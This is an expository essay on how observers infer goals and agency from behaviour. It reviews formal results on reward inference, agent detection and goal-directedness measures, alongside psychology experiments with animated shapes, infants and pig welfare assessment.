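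Nobody would describe the man in any of these ways, and it is natural to hope that a preference for simple explanations would exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does the opposite. They measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and reason as follows:

1. If a pair fits, a very short program can recover the policy from it, by applying the planner to the reward. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
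2. A few extra lines of code are enough to build each of the three pairs in the table from the policy. So these pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.
3. A pair that matches human judgement also has to specify where the agent goes wrong and by how much. So it is probably more complicated than the pairs in the table.

They prove the first two steps for any reasonable programming language, and admit that one could contrive a language in which the result fails. The third step is a conjecture. To support it, they cite an experiment in which people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. The effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. To describe what these people really wanted to pay, one would need to know the size of the bias for each product, and including those numbers makes the description longer. This is plausible, but the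 third step is the weakest of the three because nobody has written down the human pair and measured it.

Armstrong and Mindermann have a second result that doesn't need the conjecture. If a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, then so do −p and −R, where −p does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Reversing two signs adds almost nothing to the length of a program, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a woman who wants to be healthy and mostly succeeds from a woman who wants to be ill and mostly fails. Moving the walls of the maze doesn't help, because the two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every maze. Someone who guessed wrong could do a great deal of harm while trying to help. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem about faulty reward signals to show that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward that fits the behaviour and under which the helper's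 shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

People nevertheless routinely judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they cannot have learned these from observing behaviour. Davidson reached much the same conclusion with his principle of charity, but Armstrong and Mindermann derive theirs from a proof.

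So if two people watch the man finish the box and both say he meant to stop halfway, their agreement is only weak evidence that he did, as with charity. People also don't all share the same assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

The proof covers only observers whose only evidence is behaviour, but people have other evidence too. They know from their own experience what it is like to eat too much and regret it, and they know that other people have similar brains. To use this evidence, an observer has to assume that what she is watching resembles her in the relevant way. That assumption is reasonable for a man, but much less so for a company or a computer program.

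### Known goals, unknown beliefs

An observer who knows what a system wants may still be unable to predict what it will do, because that also depends on what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much uncertainty remains under assumptions that favour the observer. They assume that the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise, that the system always takes the action it believes to be best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it.

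In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease whose outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure. Two patients in five have good blood pressure. Overall, treatment 0 works for two patients in five and treatment 1 for three in five, so the system prescribes treatment 1. Then a hospital wants to use it for patients who are all taking a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of how the treatments work, and both fit everything that anyone has observed. The table gives the number of successes that each model implies in every five patients once all of them take the second drug:

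| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The two who had good blood pressure anyway | 1 | 2 |
| The other three, by model A | 0 | 2 |
| The other three, by model B | 3 | 0 |
| All five, by model A | 1 | 4 |
| All five, by model B | 4 | 2 |

The system will keep prescribing treatment 1 if it has learned model A, and switch to treatment 0 if it has learned model B. The models differ only in what they predict will happen to the other three patients after the drug corrects their blood pressure, and nobody has ever observed that outcome. The system's past choices would have been the same with either model, so an observer cannot tell from them which one it has learned.

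Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. In the simplest case, where the system knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can be sure that the system will not choose treatment 0 if

P(success and good pressure | treatment 1) > P(success and good pressure | treatment 0) + P(poor pressure | treatment 0).

The inequality requires treatment 1 to come out ahead even if it fails in every unseen case and treatment 0 succeeds in all of them. Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 0. The observer cannot rule out treatment 1 either, because the comparison for it is 0.2 against 1.0. If nine in ten patients had started with good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the comparison for treatment 0 would be 0.9 against 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, and the observer could be certain that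 the system would not prescribe it.

How well an intentional description predicts a system's behaviour in changed circumstances depends on how often similar circumstances have already occurred. Two observers who agree about a system's goal and study the same records can make opposite predictions without either having made a mistake. Bellot and colleagues also prove that nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether a system regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

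### Comparing an agent with a device

These theorems leave room for an observer who is willing to state assumptions and calculate from them. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's stances into such a calculation. The observer writes down a set of possible agents and a set of possible devices, and gives each member of each set a weight. If the observer starts out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

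P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

G is the weighted average of the probabilities that the agent descriptions gave to the observed actions, and D is the same average for the device descriptions. The set that predicted the behaviour better gains probability.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their agents want one of the balloons and take a best step toward it, apart from occasional errors. Their devices choose each move by looking only at the cell ahead and at the previous move, which still allows about 280 trillion different rules. They then moved the triangle along various paths. Their figures work out to these odds:

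| Path of the triangle | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The triangle's clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than its perfect trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and few simple rules would get the triangle there. Neither set of explanations describes the random walk well, but the calculation still divides all the probability between them because it includes no others.

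On another path, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon but, before reaching it, turns back to the green one. This path overwhelmingly supports the agent description if the observer allows agents to change goals now and then, and overwhelmingly supports the device description if every agent must keep the same goal throughout. Two observers could therefore agree about the triangle's boundary, its actions and the four balloons, yet reach opposite conclusions because only one of them thinks that agents change goals.

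Orseau and colleagues don't require an agent to think ahead. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that picks strong moves without searching through future positions. A mechanical description of that network would be an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well. A thermostat is a borderline case because its mechanical and goal-based descriptions are about equally short.

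The comparison becomes less clear if a device can be any program at all. One such program computes the best way to reach a given goal, so describing something as an agent can never save more than the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting a device's computing time as well as its length. But they don't count the time an agent spends planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To correct for this, they suggest counting the length of each goal twice. The observed system doesn't determine that number, and an observer who counted goals three times would find somewhat fewer agents.

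### Degrees of goal-directedness

To find agents in a causal model, Abel and colleagues rely on the method from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2023). According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), an observer using this method has to label by hand which variables describe the world and which describe the mechanisms behind it, and gets only a yes-or-no answer.

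MacDermott and colleagues also start from a causal model, but their result is a number. They ask how much better one can predict a decision by supposing that it serves a given goal than by guessing. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row, with cheese to the left or the right with equal probability, and it moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a candidate goal, here a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
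2. For each level of success the mouse could achieve, find the policy that achieves it while being otherwise as random as possible. These policies assume nothing about the mouse except the goal and a degree of competence.
3. Take whichever of these policies predicts the mouse best, and compare it with random guessing.

Randomness in this sense is entropy, so they call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

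MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here m is one of the policies from the second step, d is what the system does, s is what it can observe when it acts, and n is the number of actions open to it. The sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. For this mouse, the best policy also moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, its average score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. MEG would be 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, if the mouse always went to the cheese, and zero if it moved at random.

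MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't depend on the units of utility, and that it is zero for any goal the system cannot affect. They note that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69. This is another example of the anti-rational pair, because the score shows that the cheese matters to what the mouse does, but not whether the mouse wants it. They suggest giving a negative score to any system that does worse than chance, which amounts to assuming that agents don't consistently act against their own goals.

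The observer also has to limit the candidate goals in advance. If "do whatever I do" counts as a goal, any creature that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score.

### An object and a lamp

An invented example shows how much an observer's conclusion depends on the rival explanations considered. An object can move left or right, and a lamp stands to its right. The object makes 9 of its first 10 moves toward the lamp. Ann and Ben both consider two kinds of agent, one that approaches the lamp and one that avoids it. They think the two kinds equally likely, and each kind makes the move that serves its goal 90% of the time. The only other explanation Ann considers is a device that moves left or right as if by coin flip. Ben considers three devices, and thinks that if the object is a device, it is equally likely to be the coin-flip device, one that moves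 right 90% of the time or one that moves left 90% of the time.

The probabilities of the sequence they saw are:

- approaching the lamp: 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0387
- avoiding the lamp: 0.1⁹ × 0.9 ≈ 0.0000000009
- coin flip: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098

Drifting right has the same probability as approaching, and drifting left the same as avoiding. The average probability for the two agents is 0.0194. For Ann, the odds in favour of an agent are 0.0194 / 0.00098, or about 20 to 1. The average for Ben's three devices is 0.0132, so for him the odds are only about 1.5 to 1.

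Ben wouldn't learn anything by watching longer, because "it approaches the lamp" and "it drifts right" predict the same moves as long as the lamp stays where it is. After a hundred moves with the same proportion to the right, Ann would be practically certain that the object was an agent, while Ben's odds would still be 1.5 to 1.

So they move the lamp to the left, and the object makes 9 of its next 10 moves to the left. After all 20 moves, Ann's odds are about 790 to 1 and Ben's about 2,360 to 1. Ben's are higher because he had put two thirds of the probability of his device hypothesis on the two drift devices, and neither fits the moves.

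Cleo has been watching too. She considers the same devices as Ben, plus a reflex that moves the object toward the brighter side 90% of the time. She gives all four equal weight.

| Observer | Devices allowed | Odds for an agent, lamp on the right | Odds after the lamp moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Coin flip | 20 to 1 | 790 to 1 |
| Ben | Coin flip, right drift, left drift | 1.5 to 1 | 2,360 to 1 |
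| Cleo | Ben's three and a lamp-following reflex | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Cleo is still undecided, and she will remain at 2 to 1 however often they move the lamp. Even that slight preference comes from her starting weights, since she gave "approach" half the weight within her agent hypothesis and the reflex a quarter of the weight within her device hypothesis.

She needs an intervention for which a goal and a reflex would produce different movements. They could put a glass screen in front of the lamp, with a gap so far to one side that the object has to move away from the light to get through. An object that only follows light will press against the glass. If this one goes around, Cleo can add a rule for screens to her reflex, and later another for ramps. Each rule makes her device description longer, and eventually "it wants to reach the lamp" will be a much shorter way to predict the same moves,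 as with AlphaGo. But Cleo and Ann would have to agree on how much length counts against a description, and they can't settle that by watching the object move.

Anyone who uses MacDermott and colleagues' measure is in Ann's position, because the measure compares the goal only with random guessing. If the cheese were always on the right, a clockwork mouse that could only turn right would get the maximum score of 0.69. The mouse in their own example can't get a high score this way because the cheese changes sides.

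### Goals for every machine

Cleo's trick of adding rules to a device also works in reverse, since an observer can always invent a goal that fits the device's behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves this for an observer who knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer attributes to the system a picture of its surroundings, which need not be accurate, and an event that would count as success. The attribution is permissible if a perfectly rational agent with that picture, aiming to make success happen at least once, could behave in the same way.

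Every system has a permissible attribution, but some attributions are trivial, because any behaviour is rational if success is certain whatever the system does. A stricter requirement is that the goal and beliefs make the observed behaviour the only rational one. McGregor and colleagues prove that only deterministic systems, which always respond in the same way to the same history, can meet this requirement, and that all of them can. One can construct such an attribution by supposing the system believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would make success permanently impossible, which leaves that behaviour as its only rational option.

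McGregor, timorl and Virgo describe the result as a kind of "no-go theorem" for recognising agents by some special feature of their behaviour, and they say that methods such as Orseau and colleagues' have to overcome it. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they go further and question whether anyone can, even in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents in this way.

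The theorem rules out a test that uses no assumptions, but it is a much weaker objection to the work of Orseau and colleagues, who assume that their agents want one of four balloons and know where the walls are. Those assumptions exclude beliefs as strange as the clock's. Even if an observer allowed such beliefs, describing them would take at least as long as describing the clock's behaviour, because the description has to include every tick. McGregor and colleagues doubt that explaining a real system by such a belief would often be useful, and they acknowledge that their framework lacks Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others. They think the missing element may be a limit on how much the agent can compute or remember.

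Such limits can change which behaviours a goal explains. In a well-known puzzle, an absent-minded driver has to leave the motorway at the second exit to get home, but cannot remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always turns off, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses his exit, so his best plan is to decide at random at each exit. His goal makes random behaviour the only rational choice, which no goal could do for an agent with a perfect memory. An observer who watches him turn off on some evenings and not on others may say either that he doesn't care where he goes or that he wants to get home but can't remember which exits he has passed.

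McGregor and colleagues also found that beliefs and goals are hard to infer separately from behaviour. Suppose an animal needs to find food at least once but can't sense whether it has. Its first try succeeds 90% of the time, in which case it ends up in place X. Otherwise it ends up in place Y. The two places look the same to it, but getting food in Y requires a different action than in X. The animal should always do what works in Y, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. An observer who didn't know that one success was enough would conclude that the animal believed it was in Y, although the animal's evidence makes X nine times as likely.

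### Which cheese, and whose plan?

In the lamp example, Ann, Ben and Cleo at least knew which goals were possible. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can list every possible goal outside such toy cases. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or the protein in it, or it may want to stop being hungry or to keep the cheese from another mouse. An observer can always make a goal more detailed by adding a condition, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit both versions.

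Some of these questions are easy to test. An experimenter can replace the cheddar with mozzarella, or feed the mouse first and see whether it still runs. Amin and Singh's procedure would need only a small number of trials to rank all the states the experimenter has listed. But if fresh and stale cheese are a single state on the list, no number of trials will reveal that the mouse prefers fresh. An observer can keep the list short by including only distinctions that affect the predictions she needs. Somebody who plans to change the recipe needs to know whether the mouse wants the protein or the fat, but somebody setting a trap doesn't, so they may reasonably describe the same mouse as having different goals.

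Rajcic and Søgaard also give some odd cases that they think cause trouble for MEG, MacDermott and colleagues' measure. In one, there is no cheese in the grid, so a wandering mouse does as well as any mouse could. In another, a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. They conclude that the measure is too permissive, since any agent would count as directed toward things it cannot influence. I think this misreads the score. In both cases every move is equally good, so the most random policy is a coin flip and MEG is zero, which means that the goal doesn't help to predict the mouse's moves. They are right that a zero doesn't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese in an empty grid from one that has no interest in it. The paralysed patient who intends to raise her hand would also score zero. One remedy, which Rajcic and Søgaard credit to Everitt and colleagues, is to measure what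 a system can do before asking whether it uses that ability.

Their objection about several agents is stronger. Suppose two mice are after the same cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The second mouse may have a poor sense of smell or be bluffing. To tell which, the first mouse has to consider what the second thinks the first will do, which depends on what the first thinks the second will do. Existing methods can solve such problems as games, but the work grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and the observer has to assume from the start whether the mice are cooperating or competing.

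An observer can avoid some of this by recording how the second mouse behaves and treating it as part of the first mouse's surroundings, like a moving wall. That works as long as the second mouse keeps behaving the same way. But if the observer intervenes, say by moving the cheese, the second mouse may change its behaviour too, and it will be unclear which mouse the intervention tested. Observers can largely avoid this difficulty when they study one animal in a cage, but not when they study a committee or a market, because everyone in it is responding to everyone else.

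Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a system's goal can be identified from its internals instead of its behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a second program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of numbers can do the same job. But the numbers determine everything that such a network does, so if the two groups behave differently, their numbers must differ in a way that explains it. The experiment shows that the program couldn't find this difference, which they acknowledge may be a limitation of the program.

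Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure" and that it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. If an objective measure is one that requires no assumptions, every theorem in this section supports their conclusion. But Ann's 20 to 1 is relative to her assumptions only in the way that a velocity is relative to a frame of reference. Ben can adopt her assumptions and get her answer, and both can say which intervention would bring them to agree. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to accept that such measures are useful in practice even if goals are elusive in theory, provided that researchers state their modelling assumptions prominently and use the measures only where those assumptions are appropriate.

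They propose watching how groups of agents behave in realistic simulations instead of looking for goals. An observer could record whether a system persists when something blocks it, or whether it follows the group's norms, without attributing goals to it. They note that people may use AI systems differently in future, so a simulation that is realistic today may not stay realistic. Bellot and colleagues' result also applies here. A system that behaves well in every simulated hospital may have learned either of two models that differ only about a drug the simulations left out.

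## Experiments on moving shapes, infants and animals

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people share many of the assumptions they need to infer goals. If so, people should often describe the same behaviour in the same way. Psychologists have tested this by showing many people the same short film, usually one containing only simple shapes, and comparing their descriptions. Shapes have no goals or feelings, so when viewers agree that a triangle is angry, their agreement shows only what people tend to see in that kind of motion.

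### A fight between triangles

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described living things, mostly people and in two cases birds. The exception wrote about triangles entering a rectangle, though she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 reported that the two triangles fight, that the large one gets shut in the rectangle and tries to get out, and that it later chases the other two shapes.

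Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36 women, to interpret the movements as the actions of people, and gave them a list of questions.

| Question | Most common kind of answer | Women who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of person is the big triangle? | Aggressive | 35 |
| Why did the circle go into the house? | To hide or find protection | 33 |
| What did the big triangle do when they were in there together? | Chased, trapped or attacked the circle | 27 |
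| Why did the two triangles fight? | They were two men fighting over a woman | 18 |
| What kind of person is the little triangle? | Brave | 17 |

If we pick two of these women at random, there is a 94% chance that both called the big triangle aggressive, but only about a one in three chance that they gave the same kind of cause for the fight. Eleven women thought the big triangle was simply a bully, and one thought it was an angry mother whose two children had come home late. The difference is partly due to how Heider and Simmel counted, because they treated 19 different expressions, from "irritable" to "power-loving", as a single answer. Still, the women agreed much more about what the triangle did than about why.

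The experimenters told the second group that the shapes were persons and their movements were actions, and asked "Why did the two triangles fight?", which presupposes a fight. The first group received none of these assumptions but also reported a fight, so the questions alone can't have produced such reports.

Viewers of the film also have fewer choices to make. Each shape has a sharp, unchanging outline, which settles its boundary. The source of a movement is less obvious. When a triangle and the door move together, nothing in that movement shows which is moving the other, yet every viewer said that the triangle moved the door. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the rest of the film, where the triangle moves by itself and the door never does. If it had been the other way round, they thought, viewers would have seen the door push the triangle. Abel and colleagues' wrecking ball raises the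 same question about the source of movement, and viewers of this film all have the same evidence for answering it.

A third group, of 44 women, watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied so much that Heider and Simmel gave up trying to count them. In one, the big triangle is a man, the small one is Evil and the house is Fate. In another, the triangles are a husband and wife who quarrel over their child. In the original film, the big triangle follows the other two shapes around the house, and almost everyone calls this a chase. In the reversed film, the other two follow the big triangle. Of the nine women who clearly said who was responsible for this movement, four said that the pair chased the big triangle and five said that it led them, for instance because it was a businessman who wanted to show them a house. The shapes and their paths were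 the same in both films, so the agreement about the original must have depended largely on the order and direction of events.

Later studies have repeated the main finding. In *"Apparent Behavior" Revisited* (1973), viewers rated the same shapes on fixed adjective scales, and their ratings supported Heider and Simmel's descriptions. In *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, Ratajska, Brown and Chabris (2020) made 32 new colour films for 66 participants. According to the review *When shapes are more than shapes*, the study showed that other shapes can also convey a story, that the story need not be about conflict, and that 13 to 23 seconds is long enough to tell it.

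Ratajska and colleagues designed each film to depict a particular plot, so viewers who recognise the plot have understood what the film-makers meant to show. Similarly, readers of a comic strip agree about what is happening because the artist drew it that way. But when people watch a real company or fox, nobody has arranged its behaviour to depict a plot.

### When people see a chase

Heider and Simmel moved cardboard shapes by hand, so they could only guess which features of the motion made viewers agree. Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009), in *The Psychophysics of Chasing*, used a computer to control one of these features. One disc, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep", among similar discs that moved at random. The experimenters varied how far the wolf's heading could stray from the direct line to the sheep, an angle they called chasing subtlety. Participants had to find the chase in one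 task, and in another they steered the sheep and tried not to get caught.

People readily noticed a wolf that headed straight for the sheep, and noticed it less and less as the angle grew. But a wolf that strays a good deal can still be an effective hunter. Suppose that it is equally likely to take any heading up to θ on either side of the direct line. Its average progress toward the sheep, as a share of the distance it travels, is

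sin θ / θ, with θ in radians.

That comes to 95% for an angle of 30 degrees, 83% for 60 and 64% for 90. The wolf makes no progress only at 180 degrees, when it moves at random. Gao and colleagues used the term "stalking" for pursuit that is real but hard to see.

In these experiments, unlike Heider and Simmel's, a viewer can be wrong about which disc is steering toward which, because the program calculates the wolf's heading from the sheep's position. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted this kind of feedback as purpose, but the steering is a fact even if one rejects their definition. Several people watching a wolf stalk a sheep might all wrongly agree that nothing was following the sheep.

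Observers can also agree that they see a pursuit when there is none. In *The Wolfpack Effect*, Gao, McCarthy and Scholl (2010) showed viewers dart-like shapes that moved at random but always pointed at a certain disc. Viewers had a strong impression that the darts were hunting the disc together.

Timing also affects what people notice. *Chasing vs. Stalking* interrupted the wolf's pursuit and found that participants could still detect it fairly well if the wolf stood still or jiggled on the spot between attacks, but did much worse if it spent long stretches moving at random. People also have to look for a chase. In the experiments of *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, each extra item on the screen slowed the search for a chase twice as much as it slowed the search for objects of the same colour. So when two people disagree about whether a crowded display contains a chase, one of them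 may have been looking at the wrong discs.

Varrier, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception*, removed this difficulty by using only two discs. They asked 312 people online to rate six-second clips from 0 ("moving independently") to 1 ("chasing"). Ratings were about 0.8 higher for the most direct pursuit than for the least direct. People might have been responding only to the discs turning at nearly the same time, so the researchers ran a control experiment with 308 others. In some of its clips, the pursuing disc chased an invisible disc, while the other visible disc followed the invisible disc's path rotated by 180 degrees. The two visible discs still turned together, but neither headed for the other. In these clips, ratings fell slightly as the pursuit became more direct.

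Viewers agree strongly, but the design makes agreement much easier. There are two possible pursuers and no obstacles, and the ends of the scale give viewers one goal and one rival explanation to consider. When earlier participants described such clips in their own words, their descriptions also shifted from independent motion to chasing as the pursuit became more direct, so the scale didn't create the effect.

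Viewers still needed different amounts of evidence before they leaned toward "chasing". When 240 of them rated new clips an average of 71 days later, each person's earlier ratings generally predicted their new ones better than the average of everyone else's ratings did. So part of the disagreement came from stable differences between people, which more clips wouldn't have removed. Some people may see a chase sooner than others, or they may see the same thing but be readier to use the top of the scale. Varrier and colleagues accept that reports can reflect both.

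### Infants who expect a short path

Adults may describe shapes as they do because they have watched cartoons and heard thousands of stories. Babies have much less such experience. In *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) showed one-year-olds a small circle that repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. When the infants had lost interest, the experimenters removed the barrier. The small circle then either made the same jump as before or went straight across.

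Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect. Once the barrier was gone, they looked longer at the familiar jump than at a straight path they had never seen, as if they expected the circle to take the shorter way. If they had learned only how the circle moves, the straight path should have surprised them more. The experimenters also tested infants who had first seen the circle jump when the barrier was not in its way. These infants didn't look longer at the jump afterwards, presumably because the circle had never seemed to take an efficient path.

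*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) summarises later work by Gergely, his colleague Gergely Csibra and others, which found that infants who know any two of the obstacles, the goal and the action can infer the third. For example, if a screen hides the middle of a shape's path and an infant sees the shape jump on its way to a goal, the infant expects an obstacle behind the screen.

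Researchers are still studying how early this begins. Liu and Spelke (2016) note that by the age of five, children assume that other people have planned their actions to get the most benefit for the least effort. Their own experiments, with 60 infants in all, found that six-month-olds already expect an agent to take the most efficient path available. The infants expected this even of an agent that had previously moved inefficiently, so they seem to have brought the assumption of efficiency with them and kept it despite evidence to the contrary. This resembles Davidson's principle of charity, although he thought that the principle applied only to creatures with language.

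The experiments don't show that infants think the circle wants anything. Gergely and colleagues proposed that infants take a "teleological stance", relating an action to a goal and to the obstacles without attributing beliefs or desires. A one-year-old and an adult could both expect the circle to go straight even if only the adult thinks it has a mind. The set-up also leaves them little to disagree about, because there is one obvious destination, the barrier is in plain view, and the circle always takes an efficient path when the barrier is in the way.

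### Working backwards from a path

Baker and colleagues turned the expectation of efficiency into a mathematical model of how people judge goals. They call it inverse planning. A planner works forward from a goal to a route, and an observer who has seen part of the route works back to the goal. This is the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning, but Baker and colleagues were asking whether people solve it in this way, not whether the answer is correct. With Bayes' rule, the model becomes

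P(goal | path, maze) ∝ P(path | goal, maze) × P(goal | maze).

To calculate the middle term, one has to say how an agent with a given goal would move. In Baker and colleagues' mazes, a shape can move to any of the eight neighbouring squares or stay where it is. A step north, south, east or west costs 1, as does staying put, and a diagonal step costs √2, or about 1.41. The agent prefers moves that begin a cheap route, but it sometimes makes mistakes:

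P(move | goal, maze) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the cheapest route that begins with that move).

β measures the agent's competence. At β = 0 the agent moves at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always taking the best route.

Suppose that goal A is four squares east of the shape and goal B is four squares away along the north-east diagonal. The shape steps east. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that its first move could only be east or north-east, and let β be 2.

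| | If it wants A | If it wants B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cheapest route that begins east | 4.00 | 6.24 |
| Cost of the cheapest route that begins north-east | 4.83 | 5.66 |
| Probability of stepping east | 0.84 | 0.24 |

If the two goals were equally likely to begin with, the probability that the shape's goal is A is now 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.24), or 0.78. If a wall had blocked the north-east square, the shape would have had to step east whichever goal it had, and the probability would have stayed at 0.5. An observer who saw the same step but hadn't noticed the wall would be too confident that the goal was A.

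One has to decide in advance what counts as a goal. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who is walking down the street when she stops, turns and runs the other way. If she can have only one goal, she must have been walking erratically. If goals can change, perhaps she changed her mind. If a goal can have parts, she may have dropped off a letter on her way to somewhere else. They built a model for each possibility, plus a simpler rule based only on low-level motion cues, and compared them all with people's judgements in three experiments. Participants watched shapes move through mazes with marked goal objects, and judged the goal during the movement, judged it afterwards, or predicted what the shape would do next.

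The results supported the view that people infer goals in a roughly rational way and can think of goals in more than one form. *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) presented an earlier version of the model, which matched adults' predictions and roughly accounted for what infants expect. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to scenes in which one agent helps or obstructs another. The agents in its model plan with each other in mind, and the model fitted people's judgements better than a rule based on visual cues.

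The mazes avoid most of the difficulties that mathematicians have found in inferring goals. The model assumes that the agent can see the whole maze, which excludes the false or unknown beliefs that concerned Bellot and colleagues. The possible goals are objects on the screen. β is always positive, which rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed agent, which wants to avoid A and is bad at it. People don't seem to consider such an agent either, which is probably much of why the model predicts their judgments so well. When the model and a participant both choose A, their agreement depends on this shared, unchecked assumption.

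### Viewers who see something else

Observers agree less when the films are less clear. Varrier and Finn (2022), in *Seeing social*, analysed the answers of 823 adults who had watched ten 20-second clips for a large brain-imaging project. Viewers were asked whether the shapes were having a "mental interaction" and could answer yes, no or not sure. Five of the clips were designed to look social and five to look random. Nearly everyone agreed that the shapes in "Billiards" and "Drifting" were not interacting mentally. Viewers disagreed much more about a clip with four circles, a triangle and a long rectangle, which was designed to look random, and about one in which a circle appears to fish.

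Going by the labels, the viewers were also a little too ready to see minds. When they were sure of their answer, they chose "social" 52.9% of the time, although only half the clips were meant to be social. They were unsure about 9.4% of the "random" clips but only 2.7% of the "social" ones. Varrier and Finn argue that it makes little sense to mark such answers right or wrong, and they sorted the brain scans by what each person reported instead.

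Instructions can lead people to see social meaning in moving shapes, but may be less effective at stopping them from seeing it. Grossman, Torabian and colleagues (2024), in *Social and Perceptual Attributions Derived from Moving Shapes*, cite a 2008 experiment in which a cue led viewers to find social meaning in simple animations. Baker and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which adults attributed mental states to the shapes even after being told not to.

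Many autistic people describe these films differently. In the best-known study of this, published in 2000, the psychologist Ami Klin showed Heider and Simmel's film to 20 people with autism, 20 with Asperger syndrome and 20 others, and scored how many elements of the usual social story each person mentioned. The autistic and Asperger groups mentioned only about a quarter of these elements, and about a third of what they attributed to the shapes was unrelated to that story. They also seldom used words for thoughts and feelings.

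Someone who says that a triangle entered a rectangle has made no mistake about the film, although researchers have usually described such results as poor performance. Klin's scores measure how close a description comes to the one most people give. This is useful because a person who sees the film differently may find it harder to discuss it with others. But a low score doesn't show that the person is worse at working out what the triangle wants, because the triangle doesn't want anything. The Transmitter's *People's perceptions of social animations don't always square with researchers' labels* reported that viewers without autism don't always match the official answers either.

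### Pigs in the observers' own words

Unlike triangles, many animals plausibly have wants and feelings, so an observer's description of them may be true or false. Françoise Wemelsfelder, who studies animal welfare, developed a way to measure whether people agree about an animal without telling them which words to use. She and her colleagues described it in *Assessing the "Whole Animal"* (2001). In free-choice profiling, each observer first watches some animals and writes down her own terms for how they behave, such as "bold" or "edgy". She then watches again and marks how strongly each term applies to each animal.

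Cohen's kappa is no use here, because the observers haven't chosen from the same list. Wemelsfelder used a technique called generalised Procrustes analysis, which compares how the observers arrange the animals. Each observer's scores place every pig at a point in a space with one dimension for each term, so that pigs with similar scores lie close together. The analysis moves, turns, flips and stretches these arrangements until they match as closely as possible. If Xᵢ is the centred table of observer i's scores, it minimises

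Σ ‖ sᵢXᵢRᵢ − C ‖²,

where sᵢ stretches or shrinks the arrangement, Rᵢ turns or flips it, and C is the average of all the adjusted arrangements. Some match would appear by luck, so the researchers shuffle each observer's scores among the pigs many times and check whether the real scores match better than the shuffled ones. They did. The observers also largely repeated their assessments when they saw the pigs again.

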